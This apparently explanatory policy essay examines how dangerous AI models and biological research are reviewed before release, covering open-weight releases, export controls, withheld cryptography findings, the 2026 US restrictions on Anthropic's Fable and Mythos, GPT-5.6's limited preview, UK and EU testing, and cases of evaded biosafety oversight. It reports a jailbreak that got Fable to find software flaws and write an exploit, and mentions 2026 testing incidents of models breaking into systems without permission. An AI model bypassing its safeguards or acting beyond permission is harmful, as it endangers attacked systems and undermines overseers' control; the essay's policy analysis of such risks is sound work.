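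### What others have already released

Developers often defend an open release by pointing out that it adds little to what people can already download. This is a reasonable test, and often the right one. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, higher than Moonshot's own K3.1 Pro, so a hacker who wanted the stronger of the two would choose DeepSeek's.

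But if every developer uses this test, the level of danger can rise without anyone deciding that it should. A developer can call the added risk small whenever its new model is at most slightly better than the last. Between K3 and K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's own score on the test rose by nearly 48 percentage points. A fixed limit, such as a level of hacking ability above which nobody publishes weights, would prevent this drift. But it would work only if all the leading open developers accepted it, and they compete with each other and are in different countries.

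Moonshot also used a modern form of staged release, offering K3.1 Pro through its own service from October 23, 2026, before publishing the weights on November 4. Twelve days is long enough to notice an obvious fault, but probably too short for outsiders to study a model of nearly three trillion parameters and for Moonshot to correct what they find. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a far weaker model, took almost nine months.

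### Export controls

Governments can use export law to control a release, as the Dutch government did when it required a licence for Fouchier's paper. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether such papers need a licence.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but not access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

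The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemption is sensible, because a licence cannot recover files that people around the world have copied. A similar US rule, issued in January 2025, controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The next administration dropped the rule that May.

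Export controls are a poor substitute for safety review. Export officials mainly ask whether a rival country would gain something valuable, although China's commerce ministry says that preventing misuse is one of its aims. A model can help someone make a weapon even if it has little commercial value. Simplified licensing could still let Chinese officials examine some open models before release, depending on how the final rules treat technology that is not yet public.

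### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

AI companies now also have to decide whether to publish what their models discover. On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency named neither the companies nor the vulnerable algorithms.

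Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the new post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the flaws promptly and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), they will not publish their methods.

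The NSA was careful not to point to the flaw. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the agency told operators in its guidance to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies, but did not identify any as weakened. Every capable laboratory in the world could still infer from the announcement that there was a flaw to find. If the NSA had said nothing, it would have avoided revealing this, but operators would have had no reason to hurry.

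Secrecy suits this case much better than it suited the H5N1 papers, because users can switch to post-quantum standards that already exist. People in 2012 could not replace their immune systems. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and eight large technology companies backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Once most users have switched, publishing the methods will do little harm.

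The switch to new encryption may take longer than the weaknesses can be kept secret. A presidential order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could well do the same. According to the NSA, spies have also begun to collect encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, and new encryption cannot protect the copies they already have.

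Secrecy also makes the claims hard for outsiders to check. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose Ollie Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but independent cryptographers have to take this on trust. The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging when to publish, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them and could benefit from a flaw few others know about. It is somewhat reassuring that the agency pressed for a faster repair in this case.

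That same week Anthropic did publish a different result, a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new standards. It first showed the work to outside cryptographers and the government. The attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical, so publication put nobody's data at immediate risk and let experts look for improvements. Anthropic's two decisions are consistent if the test is whether an attacker could use the result before defenders could respond.

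### When openness is worth the risk

Publishing results lets others find mistakes and informs the people who build defences, who often don't know the people who discovered the threat. Releasing model weights has similar benefits. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to a company, and a safety researcher can examine its internal workings without the developer's permission. A security team can use it to find flaws in its own software, though attackers can also use it to search that software for flaws.

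Whether to publish results or release a model depends partly on how quickly defenders can act. A software company may fix a flaw within days of learning about it, so wide access to a model that finds flaws could make its products safer, although many customers will be slow to install the fix. A new vaccine takes months to develop at best, and then people have to receive it. The case for withholding is therefore stronger for methods of making pathogens than for most hacking tools.

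Waiting has value because a developer can always release a model later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model's weights brings benefits worth 1 unit a month but has a 5% chance of enabling harm worth 200 units. Suppose also that three months of testing would show whether it would enable that harm. Immediate release carries an expected loss of 10 units, while waiting for the results forgoes 3 units of benefit. If the chance of harm were 1%, the expected loss would be 2 units, and publishing at once would be better.

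Real tests are less conclusive, and delaying a release for testing does less good if a competitor is about to release a similar model. Developers therefore benefit more from agreeing on a testing period than from each choosing its own. The period should be long enough for outside testers to retrain the model for harmful purposes, because some people who download it will try to do the same.

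## Government review before an AI model is deployed

Government laboratories are an obvious choice of outside tester, because they can draw on secret intelligence about attackers and do not need the developer's business. Government review is already compulsory for some biological products. For example, an American company cannot sell a new vaccine until the Food and Drug Administration has examined its trial results and licensed it under published rules. The United States has no such law for AI models. It has had a review since June 2026, but the government calls it voluntary and its rules are not public.

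### Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. It offered Mythos only to selected users and later prepared Fable, a version with more safety filters, for everyone else (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A restricted release like this gives maintainers of important software some time to fix its flaws before attackers have a comparable tool.

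The announcement began the process that led to Executive Order 14409, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from a liberal think tank. President Trump signed the order on June 2. Besides the classified cyber benchmark for identifying "covered frontier models", it called for a voluntary framework that agencies would design together with developers. Under the White House order, a developer can use the framework to:

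- ask whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait much longer. A draft of the order would have asked for up to 90 days before public release, the same time the ITPRB has to review a biology proposal. The final version shortened the period after industry representatives argued it would slow down products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

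The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Ten days later, the government used a different law to force two models off the market.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that,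 according to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected.

Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials. On June 12 the administration spent hours trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

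At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

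The government published neither the letter nor its legal basis. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Act lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

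The bypass seems to have been minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had only asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

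A source familiar with the government's thinking countered that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. Officials may have had other evidence that they kept secret. On the public evidence, though, attackers could still get everything in Amazon's report from other models after Fable was removed.

The government restored access in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day.

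Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. The company promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff during tests, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

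### GPT-5.6 and the limited preview

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, the White House's science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

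OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over who took part. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were participating. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), Roytburg and Nolan reported that the government had to approve customers before they got access. OpenAI also wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

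The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, the company announced that it would launch GPT-5.6 publicly on July 9. OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government, according to Fortune (2026). A White House official denied this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop* on GPT-5.6, 2026).

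OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during the process, but he did not describe them. They may have been important fixes or minor changes made to reassure officials. Without a published account of the changes, outsiders cannot judge whether 13 days of restricted access made GPT-5.6 safer.

The delay to GPT-5.6 was less disruptive than what happened to Fable, because Anthropic's customers lost access to a product they had already begun to use.

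### The framework completed in August

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On August 4, the administration went through the framework with staff from technology companies. The companies taking part in the process include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies.

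Everyone else has to rely on leaks, such as those in Axios' *Scoop* on the framework (2026), which cites people briefed on the meetings. They said that a covered model must have state-of-the-art abilities, pose national security risks, and be closed, meaning that its developer has not published the weights. The framework does not clearly define the first two conditions. Officials from various parts of the administration take part in each review. During the 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.

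These precautions make sense because a government collection of unreleased models would be a valuable target. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that storing sensitive model details and data on cyber threats together in federal systems could attract attackers.

The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government does not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

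The framework does not appear to have become public since. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on September 10 that the White House had not released it. That month, the non-profit Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records after a request and a lawsuit, but they revealed only a small part of the framework, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No report of a release had appeared by early December.

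Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to game, but this reason does not apply to how long a review takes, who decides, or how a company can object. The criteria and deadlines in the July 2026 biology policy are public, even though the policy's subject is at least as sensitive.

Secrecy also favours the companies that previewed the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a left-right coalition wants the framework published. A new company whose next model might qualify for review cannot plan for it without knowing what the reviewers will want.

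### What the government tests and what it leaves out

The order gives the NSA the central role and the Commerce Department's standards institute, which contains CAISI, only a consulting role, but CAISI tested both GPT-5.6 and Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department had restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly, although they may have reached that view only after June 12.

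CAISI used to be more open about its results. Then called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Later that year, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology and software development as well as hacking. Days after the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

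The benchmark now covers only cyber abilities. The framework's phrase "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, and nothing prevents officials from asking about it. But *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that people familiar with the policy described it as a way to vet cybersecurity risks. Developers test their models for biological risks under their own safety frameworks. If the government does not repeat those tests, it has to trust each company's conclusion about its own model.

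Loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and evades attempts to stop it, is harder to measure with a hacking benchmark. Such a benchmark tests whether a model can break into a computer when asked, but not whether it would do so without permission, which was the problem in the testing incidents of 2026. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a broader shift in federal policy, from making AI behave as people intend to protecting it and other systems from attack.

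The framework's most surprising gap is that it excludes open models. According to Axios, it includes a clause that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. One defence is that the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones, and many come from Chinese companies that would not submit them anyway. But if an American company built an open model as good at hacking as Mythos, the framework would exempt its release, even though open releases, unlike closed ones, cannot be taken back.

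### Voluntary review or unofficial licensing

The White House official who commented on GPT-5.6 said that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies", and that any testing or meetings were voluntary. The order contains no penalty for developers that decline to take part. OpenAI said it had chosen the limited preview as a short-term step because it was the best path to a wide launch.

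Critics answer that a request is hardly voluntary if the government has just punished a competitor for refusing one. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and when the company declined, they forced it to. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that this was "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not dare to defy the White House. An administration official nearly confirmed this, saying that any model at or above Mythos' level would need to go through the administration.

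The Center for American Progress adds that the president has taken this control without public rules or explicit authority from Congress. It imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while a favoured competitor launches. There is no evidence that either has happened. However, the Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Some observers therefore suspected that the June order was partly retaliation, and the lack of an explanation leaves that suspicion in place.

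The export controls probably did not legally contradict the order's promise not to require licences, although the Center for American Progress also calls them a stark contradiction of it. The promise covers only what the order's section on frontier models authorises, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. So although the promise seems to protect developers, it did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export law and would not prevent it from doing so again.

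A company has few ways to challenge the government. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law for challenging federal agencies, although a company could still argue that a decision violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated, which was probably the fastest way to return to the market.

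The critics describe the system more accurately for the few companies with the most capable models. For developers well below that level, the review may be optional in practice, or may not be available. Many of the critics do not object to government control itself. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and court review. Several bills in Congress would make some form of review mandatory.

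The unofficial system was at least quick to set up. Government testing of GPT-5.6 began about a month after an executive order, whereas the AI Act's main powers over frontier models took effect more than five years after the EU first proposed the law.

### Testing in Britain and powers in the EU

Britain's AISI also tests models before release, but it has no legal power to demand access or delay a launch. Developers give it access by agreement. They benefit from its expertise and can cite its findings as outside evidence, but they can also limit what it sees and when.

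AISI covers some of what the American benchmark leaves out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, includes AISI evaluations of the model's alignment and of how well overseers can monitor it, both of which are directly relevant to loss of control. The card's date suggests that the American framework had not ended British access to OpenAI's models, though it is unclear whether a foreign government can count as a trusted partner. The June export controls barred every foreign national, so they must have shut out AISI's British testers too, only days after those testers had helped to check Fable's safeguards.

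The European Commission has the formal powers that AISI lacks. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and obtain access through a programming interface or the source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

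The EU AI Act does not require the European Commission's permission before a launch. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, which can be well before training ends. Developers that have signed the code of practice also send the Commission a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally by the model's launch. The code requires them to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

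| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive order, with export law in reserve | Agreements with developers | AI Act |
| Main subject | Hacking ability of leading closed models | Several risks, including misalignment | Systemic risks, including biological misuse and loss of control |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before or after release, by arrangement | Notice during training, enforcement mainly after launch |
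| Power to stop a release | Officially none, but used in June 2026 | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Public criteria | None | Some published methods and results | Act and code of practice |
| Appeal | None under the order | Not needed | EU courts |

The EU system is the strongest on paper but the least tested. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, and its reportedly planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI would be an early test. It also needs enough specialists to examine a frontier model properly. The American government has shown that it can get a model off the market within a day, but it has yet to show that it can explain such a decision.

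### What a review just before release can catch

Testers with a finished model can measure its abilities directly and try to break the safeguards that customers will encounter. They can find a weakness while the developer can still fix it easily, and warn the operators of power grids or banks that a better hacking tool is coming. Government testers can also use secret information that a company would not have, such as the methods of foreign intelligence services.

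They cannot find every weakness, because a few testers are competing with a very large public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes an average of 10,000 hours of skilled searching to find a particular jailbreak. Testers who spend 3,000 hours before the release have about a 26% chance of finding it:

1 − e^(−3,000/10,000) ≈ 0.26

Doubling the government testers' time to 6,000 hours raises their chance of finding a bypass to only 45%. If 1,000 users then spend ten hours each looking for one, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will succeed. A model that passes review therefore still needs monitoring after launch and a plan for what to do when someone finds a bypass.

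In June nobody had agreed on such a plan, or on how bad a bypass had to be before a model should come off the market. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
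- How easily can someone find or obtain it?

Amazon's technique would score low on the first question if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. With a common scale, both sides could have argued about something more definite than whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously. But the companies drafting the scale all sell models or cloud services, so the government would need to check their scores or assign its own.

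A review at this stage also comes too late to prevent harm that occurs earlier, such as theft of the model's weights, damage from internal deployment, and break-ins during tests like those of 2026.

The administration's preference for nearly finished models makes this worse. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. That is sensible for testing safeguards, since results from an early version may not apply to the product. But the government may then first examine a model after the developer has planned its launch. The order would allow an earlier start, because it lets developers ask about models still under development. Officials could use that provision to test a model's dangerous abilities before the company's staff use it widely, then test the safeguards shortly before release.

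## How oversight has been evaded and what deters evasion

A dangerous project can escape review because someone hides it or because the people in charge sincerely believe the rules do not cover it. Punishment can discourage hiding, but it cannot clarify an ambiguous rule. One way to distinguish the two cases is to check whether anyone concealed the facts or only disagreed about how to classify them. Boston University disputed how its Omicron hybrid should be classified, but its scientists posted the experiment publicly online. EcoHealth Alliance's overdue progress report is harder to judge, because outsiders may not be able to tell neglect from concealment.

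### The mpox experiment

In 2022 Bernard Moss, a virologist at NIH's infectious-disease institute, told *Science* magazine that he planned to insert genes from a lethal strain of the mpox virus into a less deadly one, to learn what made the disease severe. The less deadly strain was also more transmissible, according to Axios (2024). NIH employed Moss, paid for his research and also reviewed its safety.

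Staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee began asking about the experiment that October. HHS and NIH told them that nobody had formally proposed or planned it. HHS did not admit that NIH had approved the work until the committee threatened a subpoena, according to The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*. Minutes show that NIH's biosafety committee approved it on June 30, 2015. In *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents*, the committee's Republican leaders listed three sets of misleading statements, including a letter from Moss himself.

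HHS replied that nobody had ever done the experiment, and that the committee knew this. Committee staff answered that they had received no documents supporting the claim, and that NIH had withdrawn its approval only after the questions began. No public evidence shows that the work took place. Proving that an experiment never happened is hard, although notebooks and freezer inventories would help. The evidence that officials misinformed Congress about the approval is much stronger. They may have meant that Moss had never scheduled this particular gene swap, but they could have explained that in their first letter.

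Moss did not have to disguise the project to avoid a review outside NIH. Mpox was not among the 15 agents on the DURC list. The project also fell outside the official definition of gain-of-function research because mpox did not count as a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project*. Yet the House staff thought the altered virus might kill 10% to 15% of the people it infected. The 2026 policy covers any biological agent and applies to NIH's own scientists, so a similar proposal would now probably go to the ITPRB.

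A criminal case involving another of the institute's laboratories concerns virus samples. On January 25, 2026, two NIH virologists landed in Detroit from the Republic of the Congo with a case containing 113 tubes. Prosecutors allege that they told customs officers it held only testing equipment. The FBI has tested 20 of the tubes and found deactivated mpox virus in 17, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *New Documents Show Years of Warnings and Workarounds* (2026). In June, prosecutors charged both men with conspiracy to smuggle the virus and with making false statements. These are allegations, and the deactivated virus probably posed little danger.

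The emails that the Senate committee's chairman released suggest why a scientist might evade the rules. In December 2021, one of the two scientists planned to bring in samples of the new Omicron variant without going through NIH's shipping office, and wrote that American researchers urgently needed them. An NIH official warned him that an improper shipment could lead to a scandal, and noted that his laboratory had no approved shipping procedures on file. Faster approval for urgent shipments would remove the excuse of urgency, and would probably prevent more violations of this kind than a larger fine.

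### He Jiankui's forged approval

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. His trial documents included an ethics approval that appeared to come from a hospital in Shenzhen. The hospital denied approving the work, and investigators for Guangdong province concluded in January 2019 that He had forged the approval. His team had also arranged for other men to take blood tests in place of the prospective fathers, who had HIV and could not legally have fertility treatment in China.

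The ethics review never took place, and nobody who relied on the certificate seems to have checked it with the hospital. Antonio Regalado, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, found the trial's entry in a Chinese register and broke the story. Several American scientists had known or suspected for months what He was doing. Some advised him against it, but apparently none reported him to the Chinese authorities. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally.

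Forgery is among the easiest kinds of evasion to prevent. A review committee can send its decision directly to the clinic, funder or journal that needs it, so the applicant never handles the document. An outside auditor of an AI model could do the same with its findings.

### The warehouse in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforces the building code in the small city of Reedley, California, saw a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found laboratory equipment, freezers, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. The FBI closed its inquiry about two months later because it believed the property held no weapons of mass destruction. Local officials returned with a warrant in March 2023, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*. The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, was a fugitive from Canada using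 a false name.

Zhu had no federal grant, so none of the funding rules applied to him. He bought pathogens from respected American laboratories, which had no general duty to check who was buying, except for the dangerous agents on the federal select-agent register. In mid-2022, before Harper saw the operation, a dissatisfied customer for COVID tests sued Zhu's company and obtained a court-ordered inspection of its site in Fresno. The inspection found animals, and pathogens stored in juice and soda containers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*. Zhu then moved to Reedley and changed the company's name.

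Federal agencies and a House committee disagree about the danger. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that three agencies traced the mice and pathogens to a failed attempt to manufacture COVID tests, and found no risk to humans. The House Select Committee on the CCP considers the risk unknowable, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) refused to test any samples even though many vials had coded labels or none. Newsweek reported that the CDC "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism. The agencies' explanation of what Zhu was doing fits the evidence of fraud at his trial, and even the committee thought that the labelled pathogens, apart from Ebola, did not suggest a weapons programme. But nobody can be sure that the unlabelled vials were harmless if they were never tested.

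In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on 12 counts of fraud, selling faulty tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). None of the counts was for keeping the pathogens. The city and county had to pay $350,000 to clear the building, according to Rep. Jim Costa's office. KTNV has linked Zhu to another illegal laboratory in Las Vegas. Requiring sellers to verify their customers, as pharmacies do for some cold medicines, might have exposed him much earlier.

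### Moving the work to another country or funder

In a well-documented case of relocation, John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, wanted to help a woman whose children had died of an inherited disease of the mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. His method put the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The FDA had not approved the technique, so Zhang's team transferred the embryo to the mother in Mexico. Zhang told *New Scientist* that there were "no rules" there. She had a boy in April 2016, and the public learned of it that September because the team chose to announce it. The FDA later told Zhang that he could not legally use the technique in the United States.

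Pathogen research can also fall outside American rules, as the horsepox project did. Its scientists used a Canadian laboratory and private money, although nothing suggests that they did so to avoid review.

The 2026 policy makes it harder for a scientist to escape oversight by finding a private sponsor, because a university with federal life-science funding must report privately funded work too. But Baer (2026) points out in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* that it is unclear how this rule applies to joint ventures, affiliated hospitals and separately incorporated research foundations. A university might therefore be able to avoid reporting a project by placing it in a legally separate foundation. Agencies could prevent this by counting all the organisations that a university controls as one institution.

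| Type of case | Example | Check that failed | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed plan | Mpox experiment | Review of misuse did not apply, and officials misinformed Congress | The scientist in an interview, then a House committee |
| Undeclared samples (alleged) | Tubes from the Congo | Declaration at the border | Customs officers |
| Forged approval | He Jiankui | Nobody verified the certificate | A journalist |
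| Laboratory outside the system | Reedley | Most pathogen sales required no check on the buyer | A building-code officer |
| Work moved abroad | Embryo transfer in Mexico | American rules stopped at the border | The doctor's own announcement |

No research review board discovered the problem in any of these cases. Boards may stop other violations quietly, so famous failures are a biased sample. But the cases do show that it is useful for outsiders to see what is going on. Regalado needed a public trial register, and the House committee needed minutes. GAO found that HHS tells other federal bodies how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens but does not report this more widely.

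### Penalties in the 2026 policy

The ITPRB may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations a year, but the policy sets no minimum, so the board could audit none.

Under the U.S. Government policy, a deliberately false attestation can bring the same penalties as failing to report DGOF research, namely loss of current federal funding and up to five years without new life-science funds. An agency may also treat a scientist's violation as the institution's own, which gives universities a strong reason to check what their scientists sign.

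The policy could also support lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. By mid-January 2027, agencies should add a term to every life-science award stating that compliance is "material" to payment. A recipient who knowingly lies about compliance could then owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person can bring such a case on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Baer notes that the provision's reach will depend on how agencies word their awards.

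Universities have reason to take the threat seriously. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle a claim that it had used falsified research data to obtain and keep federal grants. The former employee who brought the case received $33.75 million.

The False Claims Act covers people who know that a statement is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard the truth, but not those who make an honest mistake. The policy's own penalties apply even to a scientist who merely fails to recognise unexpected DGOF research. If a mistake can be punished as severely as a lie, someone who discovers an old mistake has less reason to report it. Agencies could promise leniency to scientists who described their experiments accurately and came forward on their own, even if they had classified the work wrongly.

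### When the threat is large enough

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the threat of punishment depends on both its size and the chance of getting caught. For a false attestation, the condition for deterrence is:

audit rate × detection rate × penalty > gain from avoiding review

The detection rate is the chance that an audit exposes the lie. Consider a laboratory that depends on federal grants, with these invented figures:

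- It receives $1 million a year in federal money and would lose all of it for five years, a penalty of $5 million.
- Review would delay a new project by six months, at a cost of $200,000 in salaries and idle equipment.
- Review also carries a 10% chance that the funder refuses the project, which is worth $1 million to the laboratory. That adds $100,000, so the total gain from avoiding review is $300,000.
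- An audit exposes a false attestation half the time.
- The scientist cares only about money and estimates the chances correctly.

If the board audits 25% of attestations, the expected penalty is $625,000:

0.25 × 0.5 × $5,000,000 = $625,000

This is more than twice the gain, so lying loses money on average. If the board audits only 5%, the expected penalty falls to $125,000 and lying becomes profitable. The break-even audit rate is 12%.

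NIH makes roughly 10,000 new research awards a year, so auditing 12% of them would mean 1,200 audits, probably too many for a part-time board. But most of those projects could not produce a dangerous microbe. If 1,000 of them involved altering microbes, the board could audit a random 12% of that group and do only 120 audits. The policy calls for random audits but does not clearly forbid limiting them to such a group.

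Colleagues can deter lying as much as auditors can. Suppose the board audits 5% of attestations, which gives it a 2.5% chance of exposing a lie. If there is also an independent 10% chance that someone in the laboratory reports the lie, the total chance of exposure rises to about 12%, and the expected penalty rises to about $610,000. That is almost as high as the expected penalty if the board audited 25% of attestations and colleagues reported nothing.

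Most scientists would not lie even if they stood to gain, and many would fear disgrace more than losing a grant. The balance of gain and risk matters because a few would lie, and because the honest majority may resent following rules that others break without being punished.

### The same calculation for an AI company

Now suppose an AI company with annual revenue of $50 billion skips a three-month risk assessment that the EU's AI Act requires. The maximum fine at this size is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion. The other assumptions are again invented:

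- Skipping the assessment lets the company release its new model three months earlier everywhere.
- The model adds $10 billion a year to revenue, and half of that remains after the cost of running it. Three extra months are therefore worth $1.25 billion.
- The European Commission examines half of all such models closely, and finds a skipped assessment in half of the cases it examines.
- The Commission always imposes the maximum fine, and the company considers only the money.

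The expected fine is $375 million:

0.5 × 0.5 × $1.5 billion = $375 million

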